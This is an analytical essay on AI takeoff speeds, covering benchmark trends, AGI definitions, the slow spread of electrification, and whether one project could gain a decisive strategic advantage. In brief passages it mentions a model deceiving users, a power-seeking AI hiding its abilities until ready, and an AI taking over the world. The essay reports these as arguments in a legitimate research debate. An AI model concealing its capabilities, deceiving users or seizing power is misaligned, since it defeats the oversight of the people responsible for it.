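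*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests two reasons why a technology might advance in a jump. Either it can't work until every piece is in place, as with the nuclear bomb, or so few people are working on it that a small team can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers did. The second reason hardly fits AI, which attracts enormous money and talent, so the remaining question is whether the first does, with intelligence depending on a last missing piece.

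Annual growth during the Industrial Revolution was below 3%. On the chart of British output in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the Industrial Revolution is part of a smooth curve, and a reader couldn't tell where it began without being told. On a chart of the last 10,000 years, the same growth looks sudden. So whether a change counts as a jump depends partly on how many years the chart covers. The Industrial Revolution shows that a society can be transformed without a sudden break, but we can't infer from it how fast AI will advance.

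### Whether intelligence is an exception

The best-known argument for a missing piece comes from evolution. Yudkowsky points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the step to humans led to mathematics, spaceships and nuclear bombs. Similarly, enlarging an AI model once more might produce a jump in capability even if many earlier enlargements didn't.

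Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change that it had not previously rewarded could make their descendants much better at both. He argued that AI companies do want their systems to be useful, and if a simple change would make a product ten times better, somebody would probably already have made it. Yudkowsky answered that evolution never selected people for building nuclear power stations either, but the brains it selected for chipping handaxes were general enough to build them. He concluded that generality can extend far beyond the tasks that produced it.

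AI Impacts' survey gives Christiano some support. Sixteen of its trends concerned "features" of a product, such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but aren't its main purpose. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less robust ones. Six trends tracked something close to the product's purpose, and together they had two discontinuities, neither large. Six trends aren't many, but the difference fits the idea that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest.

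If that's right, the abilities most likely to jump would be those that developers aren't trying to improve or measure. A company that trains a model to write software may watch its programming scores closely and still be surprised by how well the model finds security holes or deceives users.

Some people expect a jump because software is easy to copy. Once a company has trained one AGI system, it could run millions of copies, and the world's supply of intelligence might suddenly increase. AI Impacts answers that people can also copy a new audio player onto many machines, but on each machine it replaces one that was only slightly worse, so they adopt it gradually. Copying couldn't create a jump, but it would magnify one if the first AGI were far better than its predecessors.

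AI's uneven skills could produce a more limited kind of jump. A self-driving car has to match human drivers in every common situation before anyone will let it drive alone, and by then it may be far better than them at noticing bicycles. If employers could replace only whole workers, the first AI good enough to replace one would already be superhuman at many skills. But employers can usually give AI part of a job first, and the jump should be smaller where they can.

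### AGI has no clear edge

Narayanan and Kapoor think this unevenness means that there is no threshold at which AI becomes AGI. They object to all three ways of defining it. A definition by impact might require AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. But whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which *AGI is not a milestone* says we shouldn't and won't do. People also couldn't apply the definition until they had tried AI in nearly every workplace, and by then they would hardly need it to know that AI was important.

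Definitions based on internal workings depend on whether a system understands causes or plans as people do. Researchers can't easily observe this, so they have used behaviour as a substitute since the Turing test, but developers keep building systems that pass behavioural tests without having the expected internals. A system that lacks humanlike internals, and is superhuman at many things but worse than a toddler at others, could still change society a great deal.

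Most people therefore define AGI by behaviour, and in practice by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. One forecasting question defines parity between people and machines by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can build a system that passes such an exam but isn't much use at work. It is also unclear which abilities belong to the system. Language models were at best mediocre at chess when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025, but a model with internet access can play at a superhuman level by downloading a chess program.

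These objections show that AGI has no clear boundary, but they don't show that AI will move slowly from clearly not being AGI to clearly being AGI. Nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap of sand, but a lorry can deliver a heap in a minute. To rule out a sudden transition, gradualists need evidence about the pace of progress, which arguments about definitions don't provide.

### Declaring AGI

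A company's announcement that it has built AGI would be weak evidence about the system, so it would not by itself establish a decisive moment. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies have enormous incentives to make such an announcement. The companies have promised AGI within a few years, part of their valuation may depend on that promise, and a reputation for leadership attracts customers and staff.

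The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 tested whether people would recognise AGI when they saw it. The dispute over whether it was AGI centred on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and manages its memory of them, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

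OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation treated 62.7% as the score to compare with other models, and said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. The Spanish newspaper Expansión ran an article titled "AGI has arrived", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it had.

On the same day, the same model either got a near-perfect score on the test or failed more than a third of it, depending on software outside the model. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view well. They had written about OpenAI's o3, a much weaker model, and AGI was no easier to recognise after seventeen months of progress.

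The dispute is less useful for testing their claim that declaring AGI has no consequences. A declaration could matter a great deal if a contract or law attached rights or duties to the term "AGI". But the decisive moment would then be created by the people who drafted the contract or law, and they could have chosen a more precise term.

### A steady index and a leaping test

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model needs scores on at least four of them. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A line that starts in April 2024 rises by about 15 points a year.

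ARC-AGI-3 gives a very different impression of the same period. The table compares three leading models on both measures, using the foundation's comparable scores.

| Model | Released | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 62.7% |

The best score was 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March, so the jump took about six months. Over roughly the same period, the index rose by 12 points, less than it usually rises in a year.

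Both records can be accurate because a benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty. Suppose a system's ability grows by the same amount every quarter. On the S-shaped curve that statisticians often use to relate ability to test results, its scores might be 1%, 5%, 27%, 73%, 95% and 99%. The score rises 46 percentage points in one quarter, although ability grew no faster then than in any other. An index avoids most of this distortion by drawing on harder tests as the easier ones stop distinguishing between models.

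Tasks with many steps make the curve steeper. A system that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete a ten-step task in about 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it in about 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the jump resembles the one on ARC-AGI-3. Similarly, planes couldn't cross the Atlantic until their range was long enough. An employer who needs all ten steps would see a useless system become useful rather suddenly, so smooth progress on an index doesn't guarantee smooth effects in any particular job.

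The arrival of reasoning models was a small jump. The best score on the index in the summer of 2024 was 130.0, and in September OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, so the gain was thirteen months of progress in under three months. By AI Impacts' method, the discontinuity was about ten months. It was about two years if the baseline is the slower pace between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

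Neither figure comes near the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. But that threshold is very hard to reach in a field that moves this fast, because ten years at the current pace would be 140 points, nearly four times the distance between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A one-year jump is small by the standards of the history of technology, but it could give one company a serious lead. Progress was also more than twice as fast after reasoning models arrived as before, which fits Grace's observation about growth rates.

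The newest figures are still close to the trend line. Astra scored about 4.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5, the previous record-holder, while the trend predicted an increase of a little over 3. That puts Astra about a month ahead of the trend, well within the index's margin of error. The trend could still change again. According to Globaia, the testing organisation METR judged in November 2026 that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration at Anthropic, though the company had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

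Equal steps on the index may also have unequal effects. The post on *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports some progress in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is the same throughout, but people would discover this only later, when somebody worked out what to measure.

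### Continuous and still fast

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast progress. Progress is discontinuous if capability, or its growth rate, suddenly jumps. Progress can be extremely fast and still continuous if it follows a single accelerating curve throughout. Gradualists often argue as if "no jump" and "slow" were the same claim.

The word "slow" causes further confusion. AI Impacts reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. On that scale, Christiano's slow takeoff would be no slower than moderate. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, quotes him describing it as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took a century, Christiano's slow takeoff would take one to ten years.

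In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made his prediction testable by stating it in terms of world output. He predicted that output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year, and similarly that it would double over eight years before it doubled in two. None of these doublings has happened yet, so the test isn't yet evidence for either side.

The test also measures more than AI capability. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose the ordinary part grows by 3% a year and the AI part, which starts out tiny, grows tenfold every year. World output begins its first one-year doubling when the AI part is about an eighth the size of the ordinary part. In the four years before that, world output has grown by only about a quarter. By Christiano's test, this takeoff would count as fast,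 even though both parts grew at constant rates.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same effect in company revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. The total sped up because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a larger part of it, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold.

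Yudkowsky has other objections to the test. Regulators might keep useful but imperfect systems off the market, and he has said that AI could destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. A system that planned to seize power might also hide its abilities until it was ready. In either case, economic output would give little warning, and this could be true even if Christiano is right that capability grows smoothly.

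### Davidson's three years

In January 2023, Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a model that estimates the speed of AI progress in years instead of calling it "slow" or "fast". He estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

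The model ranks AI systems by "effective compute", the amount of calculation used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. GPT-4 took about 10²⁴ operations to train, and Davidson's median estimate for human-level AI was 10³⁵. He guessed that the part of that increase between the 20% system and the 100% system could be anywhere from tenfold to a billionfold, and was most likely around ten-thousandfold.

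Davidson converted compute into years by modelling how investment would grow and how much AI would speed up AI research. He also included a parameter for bottlenecks, such as the wait for new chip factories. The model has sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones, and he ran it many times with different values.

The result depends heavily on guesses. Davidson expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year at first. At that pace, without help from AI research, a tenfold gap takes one year to cross and a billionfold gap takes nine. The acceleration can also disappear if bottlenecks are severe enough or if extra researchers add too little. The reviewer thought this required values that don't match ordinary economies, but conceded that an economy with 100 million artificial researchers wouldn't be ordinary. The model's "conservative" settings also removed the acceleration.

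Davidson's dates have held up less well than his method. His model put human-level AI in about 2043, and in 2023 the reviewer already thought that he had placed the surge in investment much too late, at around 2034. *AI 2027* forecasts strong AGI roughly a decade earlier than his model did. But an earlier date doesn't by itself make the transition shorter, and nobody has yet been able to check his three-year estimate. People would first have to agree that AI can do 20% of jobs, which is as hard to establish as any other milestone defined by impact.

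"Can do" here means the AI is clever enough in principle. Companies would still have to adapt it to each job and connect it to any equipment the job needs. So a gradualist could accept Davidson's three years and still expect the economy to take decades to change.

### How much the premise can support

The evidence supports a limited form of the first premise. The boundary of AGI is too blurry for reaching it to be a decisive moment in itself, and the broadest measure of AI ability has risen steadily for two years, after one change of pace. This also makes it somewhat less likely that one actor will suddenly win, because, according to AI Impacts, a decisive strategic advantage or a single all-important deployment arguably requires a large discontinuity.

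But the premise that capability advances smoothly doesn't establish how long the transition will take. If Davidson is right, AI could go from doing a fifth of all jobs to doing all of them within four years, and each month's improvement might look unremarkable. One dangerous ability could also jump while an overall index of capability rises smoothly, especially if nobody is measuring that ability. Gradualists who think the transition will take decades therefore have to argue that people, firms and laws will be slow to change.

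## How slowly AI spreads through the economy

The argument's second premise is that AI changes society only as people put it to use, and that this takes a long time. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. Gradualists support the second mostly with the history of older technologies, especially the electrification of American factories, which took about forty years. Surveys of firms that use AI have now added some direct evidence.

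### From a capable model to a changed industry

In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. With capabilities and products, that makes four stages, which he illustrates with software engineering.

Capabilities improve when companies train better language models, but programmers use those models through products such as coding agents, which can write, run and correct code. In the early adoption stage, many people tried "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI and more or less accepting what it writes. Narayanan thinks professionals have since learned that this is a poor way to build serious software, and have developed more careful ways of working with agents.

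Adaptation is the stage in which an industry's structure changes. If agents could write ten-million-line programs without bugs or security holes, it would make little sense for billions of people to share one program. Each team could have its own, and many companies might write their own software instead of buying it. Narayanan calls this speculation, but he claims that adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun even in software, which adopted AI early.

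Narayanan's World Bank slides give each stage its own measure and its own obstacles.

| Stage | Example in software | How people measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Unreliable performance |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves |
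| Adaptation | Software made for each user | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

People often predict the last stage from a measure of the first. An AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. The slides show radiology projected to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't attribute the projected growth to any known ability at which radiologists still beat AI.

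He also argues that slow adoption holds back capability. He thinks AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did for decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the normal-technology essay, raises this possibility in its subtitle, "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" If Narayanan is right, slow diffusion would support the first premise as well as the second. So far there is little sign that slow adoption is holding capability back, since Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady rate for two years while most firms were still working out what to do with AI.

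### Why electric motors took forty years to change factories

Before electricity, a typical factory had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes three drawbacks of this system. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when only a few machines were running. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work might have gone more smoothly with another layout. If a shaft broke, all the machines in a room stopped until somebody repaired it.

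Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Most early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and pulleys.

Factories gained little by switching from steam to electric power in the 1890s because power was a small part of their costs. Fuel was usually 0.5–3% of a product's cost. Even the better electric systems typically saved only 20–25% of the coal, so the saving was at most about 0.75% of total cost. In plants that needed a lot of power, steam was often still cheaper.

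The better systems used several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric had 43 such motors at its plant in Schenectady, New York. A manager could run one workshop overtime without turning every shaft in the factory, and could put workshops in separate wings.

The larger gains came when manufacturers gave every machine its own motor. This usually cost more, because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load. The combined capacity of the motors was often five to seven times that of a single motor driving the same group of machines. But without the shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings.

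In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports came from enthusiasts at engineers' meetings, so the figures may be too high. But even a tenth of that gain would have been worth more than all the coal the manufacturers saved.

Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. Manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% in the following decade. Electrification can't account for all of that growth, but the timing is consistent with it being one of the causes.

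David (1990) made this history famous among economists. He imagined an observer in 1900 who saw dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a play on the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's two main explanations for the delay. It wasn't profitable for owners to scrap factories that still worked. The country also needed architects and engineers who knew how to design the new kind of factory, and they could learn only by building many of them in different industries and places.

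Narayanan sees the same mistake in the idea that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. A company that replaces one employee with an agent and changes nothing else is doing roughly what the mill in Taftville did.

Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarises, found that it did so in Britain only after 1830. One reason was that the industries using steam were at first too small a part of the economy to affect overall productivity.

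However, the forty years overstate how long reorganisation takes, because some of that time went into making electricity usable. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower. In the early 1890s the young power companies often couldn't supply a large factory at a reasonable price, so an owner who waited in 1890 may have been right to do so.

### Slow for a country, fast for a town

If many owners were right to wait, slow adoption across the economy may be the sum of many abrupt changes at individual firms. Each firm would ignore a technology until it was good enough to pay for itself, then adopt it quickly and get most of the gain within a few years. The national curve would rise slowly because firms adopted at different times.

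*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence for this from the history of electrification. Early power companies couldn't send electricity far, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had cheap power long before others did, which mattered more to industries that used a lot of energy. Fiszbein and colleagues compared these industries with others in the same county, and tested whether the gap between them grew faster in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected a whole industry or a whole county at once.

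Productivity was already growing faster near the plants by 1900, and by 1920 it was about 10% higher there. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the affected industries had also invested more in machinery and changed their mix of jobs, so reorganisation didn't have to take forty years. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay as other studies.

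In 2005, Ann Bartel and colleagues reported a similarly quick local gain from computerised machines. But the electrification data come mostly from censuses taken ten years apart, so a gain that looks immediate could have taken most of a decade. Though faster than forty years, that is slow compared with the pace at which AI companies release models.

Suppose a country has twenty industries, and each needs two years to switch to AI once it is worth using there. If one industry starts each year, the whole country takes 21 years to switch. If all twenty start within the same two years, it takes four, even though each industry still needs two years.

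When a firm could start using electricity depended on dams and power lines. Any firm with an internet connection can use a new AI model on the day of its release, which suggests that firms could adopt AI at around the same time. Adoption might still be spread out because mistakes do more harm in some industries than in others. A marketing firm can tolerate errors that a hospital can't, and regulators will treat the two differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute analyses highly consequential tasks separately, and its case for slow adoption is much stronger for those tasks than for ordinary office work, which is a large part of a modern economy.

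### Two adoption curves

Economists often describe adoption with an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The usual formula is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where t is the year, m is the year in which half of all possible users have adopted, and k sets the speed. The share takes about 4.39 ÷ k years to rise from 10% to 90%. It rises fastest at the halfway point, by k ÷ 4 a year.

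If the rise takes twenty years, k is about 0.22 and adoption grows by about 5.5 percentage points a year at its fastest. If it takes four years, k is about 1.1 and the peak growth is about 27 points a year.

| Share of users | Twenty-year curve | Four-year curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Start | Start |
| 25% | Year 5 | Year 1 |
| 50% | Year 10 | Year 2 |
| 75% | Year 15 | Year 3 |
| 90% | Year 20 | Year 4 |

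The two curves have exactly the same shape. Neither has a jump or threshold, and no one would notice the halfway point, so a gradualist could fairly call both gradual.

The slow and fast adoption curves are very different to govern. Suppose a government notices a problem when a quarter of firms use AI, and needs three years to pass a law. By the time the law takes effect, 39% of firms use AI on the slow curve and 90% on the fast one. So the absence of a decisive moment doesn't by itself give anybody time to respond.

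For comparison, an S-curve drawn through the shares of electric power in 1899 and 1929 rises from 10% to 90% in roughly thirty years.

### What firms report in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, both writing in August 2026. If adoption follows an S-curve, at that pace it would take about twelve years to go from 10% to 90% of firms.

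The twelve-year estimate is unreliable. Rounding alone means the true figure could be anywhere from nine to sixteen years, and adoption might level off well before every firm uses AI. Answers to a yes-or-no question also don't show whether a firm drafts a few emails with AI or has rebuilt its work around it. Still, the estimate lies between the two curves. It implies that AI would spread more than twice as fast as electrification did, but slowly enough for several elections to take place along the way.

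Depth of use is harder to measure, and the evidence on it favours the gradualists. Narayanan's slides, which predate the 2026 models, report that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which corresponds to AI making people about 25% more productive in the hours when they use it.

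The consulting firm McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The companies reported these results themselves, and a manager may not know whether AI or something else raised profits. But managers would probably notice if agents were already transforming their businesses.

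AI's effects should appear earliest in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. This may be partly because writing code is only one step in making software. If coding were 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster, programmers who coded 2.8 times as fast would release only about 1.3 times as much. Firms would then be repeating what happened with the steam engine, speeding up one component while leaving the rest of the factory as it was.

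A separate problem is that downloads have not kept pace with releases, because people have limited time for new programs. Faster coding agents can't remove that limit, but agents that use software on people's behalf might.

AI sales have grown much faster than any of this. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion, after a report of just over $40 billion in August. If both figures are right, the two companies were taking in about $135 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of world output.

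That is still small, but Todd found that the revenue of leading AI companies was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. At that rate, $135 billion would grow to about 7% of today's world output in two years. Either revenue growth will slow a great deal or AI will become a major part of the economy far sooner than electricity did, and we can't yet tell which from the surveys.

Weak productivity figures don't settle whether an AI productivity boom is near. As Pethokoukis notes, firms have to invest and learn before a new technology raises their output, so it can even seem to lower productivity at first. Factory statistics in 1900 would have looked disappointing whether the productivity boom was two or twenty years away.

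### How long the gap might last

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the "diffusion gap", which he defines as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

Alexander bases his estimate on the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves this to about ten years for AI, because AI has so far spread faster than the computer did by nearly every measure, including company revenue. These are his own judgements, and he offers no model to support them.

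His main reason for expecting a shorter gap is that AI can help install itself. A company that bought computers in the 1980s had to find people who could set them up, secure them and train everybody else. A sufficiently capable AI could do all of this, starting the day after the company signs the contract. This would remove one of David's two causes of delay, the shortage of people who knew how to design the new factories. It would do less about the other, because owners might still have working equipment, long contracts and staff they didn't want to dismiss.

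Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he puts on a gap of more than ten years. He is still fairly optimistic about regulation, because he thinks it has delayed the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years, and that success in unregulated jobs will help AI companies win permission to enter regulated ones.

Alexander is closer to the gradualists than he first appears, since he gives even odds to a gap of more than ten years. They disagree more sharply about what happens during the gap. Alexander thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will go from doing most knowledge work to outperforming the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years. In most of the futures he considers likely, superhuman AI therefore exists before firms have finished adopting human-level AI.

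Electric motors improved while factories were adopting them, but they remained the same kind of technology. If AI changes more fundamentally, firms might skip a generation of systems they hadn't yet installed, and the slow spread of one generation would be a poor guide to the next. Or each new generation might restart the slow process of adoption, because firms would have to reorganise again. The history of electrification offers little evidence about either possibility.

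Surveys of AI researchers imply a much longer gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median date for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the gap was 104 years.

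These numbers are hard to interpret. Full automation is a much higher bar than Alexander's half of knowledge work, because a few professions that require human workers could delay it indefinitely. Sarma and colleagues also warn that rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Still, a forecast that shortens by 35 years from one survey to the next is too unstable to plan around.

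### Ways round the slow adopters

New firms might not have to wait for old ones to change. In 1897, the owner of a working factory had a good reason to keep it, but the Keating Wheel Company was building a new one. It put its workshops in six separate wings, which Devine thinks it probably wouldn't have done without electric power. Someone who founds an accounting firm around AI today likewise has no old procedures to replace or staff to retrain.

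New factories had this advantage throughout the electrification period, but electrification still took until the 1920s, so the entry of new firms was not enough to make it fast. New firms may speed up the spread of AI more, since people can start a software or consulting company in weeks with very little money. They would still have to win customers and get any licences they needed, and clients may want a person they can sue. I expect old firms to disappear fastest where customers care mainly about price.

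A more serious limit on the second premise is that some uses of AI don't require the wider economy to adopt it. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory before selling it to anyone. A government can buy a system for its armed forces, or a criminal group can use one to break into computers. In each case only one organisation has to learn how to use the system, rather than millions of firms. That can also be slow, because armies, for example, have their own training and procurement rules.

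Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of a technology that has large effects before it spreads widely. They changed international politics when the United States had only a handful of them, so the share of adopters would not have measured their effect.

Narayanan allows for part of this, since he accepts that recursive self-improvement could break his framework. But he argues in the keynote that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Even if he is right, a laboratory could still produce something that matters enormously for other reasons.

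### Which effects have to wait

Slow diffusion delays the effects of AI that depend on how many people and firms use it. Mass unemployment is the clearest example, because each employer has to find a way to do without its workers. Slow diffusion also delays faster economic growth, and dependence so deep that a country could no longer run its hospitals or tax offices without AI. If adoption takes twelve years or more, people will see these changes coming, and industries that adopt AI later will get some warning from what happens in the early ones.

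Slow adoption delays AI's effects less when a few users are enough to cause them. A new weapon, an unusually effective cyberattack or a scientific discovery made inside an AI company needs only one capable organisation. So does AI research, which may matter most. In these cases, the time available to respond depends mainly on how fast AI capabilities improve and who can see what the organisation is doing.

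Expectations can also have effects before adoption does. Narayanan describes people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich quickly because they think their skills will soon be worthless, and he thinks they may be wasting the best time in history to build those skills. An employer can use the prospect of automation to resist a pay rise before it has automated anything. Governments may restrict or subsidise a technology because of what they expect it to do, and those decisions can last even if the forecast is wrong.

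## Whether competition prevents one actor from gaining a lasting lead

The first organisation to get a powerful AI system can use it while the rest of the economy is still slowly adopting older ones. The argument's third premise is that such head starts stay short, because knowledge of how to build AI leaks out and rivals catch up.

### Why gradualists expect rivals to catch up

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is the number of people involved. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they point out that hundreds of thousands of AI technologists work for private companies, not in government laboratories, and they don't think anyone can keep secrets on that scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many analysts in early 2025 by coming close to the best American models. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect these analysts were still thinking of AI as something like the atomic bomb.

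They expect no country to keep a long lead in inventing new models, but they think some countries can use models better than others for a long time. They rely on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studied how technology affects the rise of great powers. An older theory attributes a country's rise to its dominance of a few leading industries, such as textiles and steam engines in the first Industrial Revolution. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, reviews Ding's book and summarizes its central claim that countries rise by adopting a general-purpose technology (one with uses in many industries) more widely than others. A country could therefore invent less than its rival and still overtake it.

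Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, but that China was well behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training, which they consider the real American advantage. They also doubt the value of American export controls on AI chips. Even supporters expect the controls to widen the gap by only a few months, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the competition to last decades.

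That inference depends on the premise that diffusion is slow. Suppose two countries follow the same adoption curve, one six months behind the other. If adoption takes twenty years, the leader is never more than about 3 percentage points ahead, but if it takes four, the gap reaches nearly 14 points.

Ding's finding also concerns economic growth over decades, so it doesn't show whether a lead of a few months would matter in a war. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of the essay, though they promise to return to it. This is a significant omission because they argue that AGI won't quickly change the world order.

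### How a short lead could do the work of thirty years

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed the gradual kind of takeoff Christiano describes, 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, with many projects making steady progress. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could take over the world if it chose to.

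Kokotajlo starts from military history. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also guesses that the Germany of 1939, moved back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of beating everyone else combined. He admits that he is not a historian, and these are guesses, but a thirty-year lead in weapons does seem enormous.

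Thirty years of progress would take 3 years if progress ran 10 times faster, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, if it ran 100 times faster. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would then be enough to dominate the world, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

No country got thirty years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could guard its technology better because a company leaks less than a whole economy. It could also "go quiet", keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others published. He saw no reason for leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, since they would still depend on ordinary people and institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four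 years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

Such a company would have the same public ideas as its rivals and more secret ones than any of them, so it wouldn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks reduce the lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But six months at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed equals 5 to 50 years of progress, so the lead would equal 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

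The Manhattan Project also counts somewhat against Kokotajlo. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it didn't take over the world. This doesn't refute him, because the United States may have been able to and chosen not to, but it shows that being years ahead in a revolutionary weapon doesn't guarantee dominance.

Rivals might also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo replied that sharing AI research is harder than organising an embargo, because research depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be just another project that could gain the advantage. That is true, but a coalition of many governments would be much less alarming than one company.

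### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his own argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas, which is how many discoveries the leader has that a rival lacks, with a lead in time, which is how long the rival will need to have as many as the leader has now.

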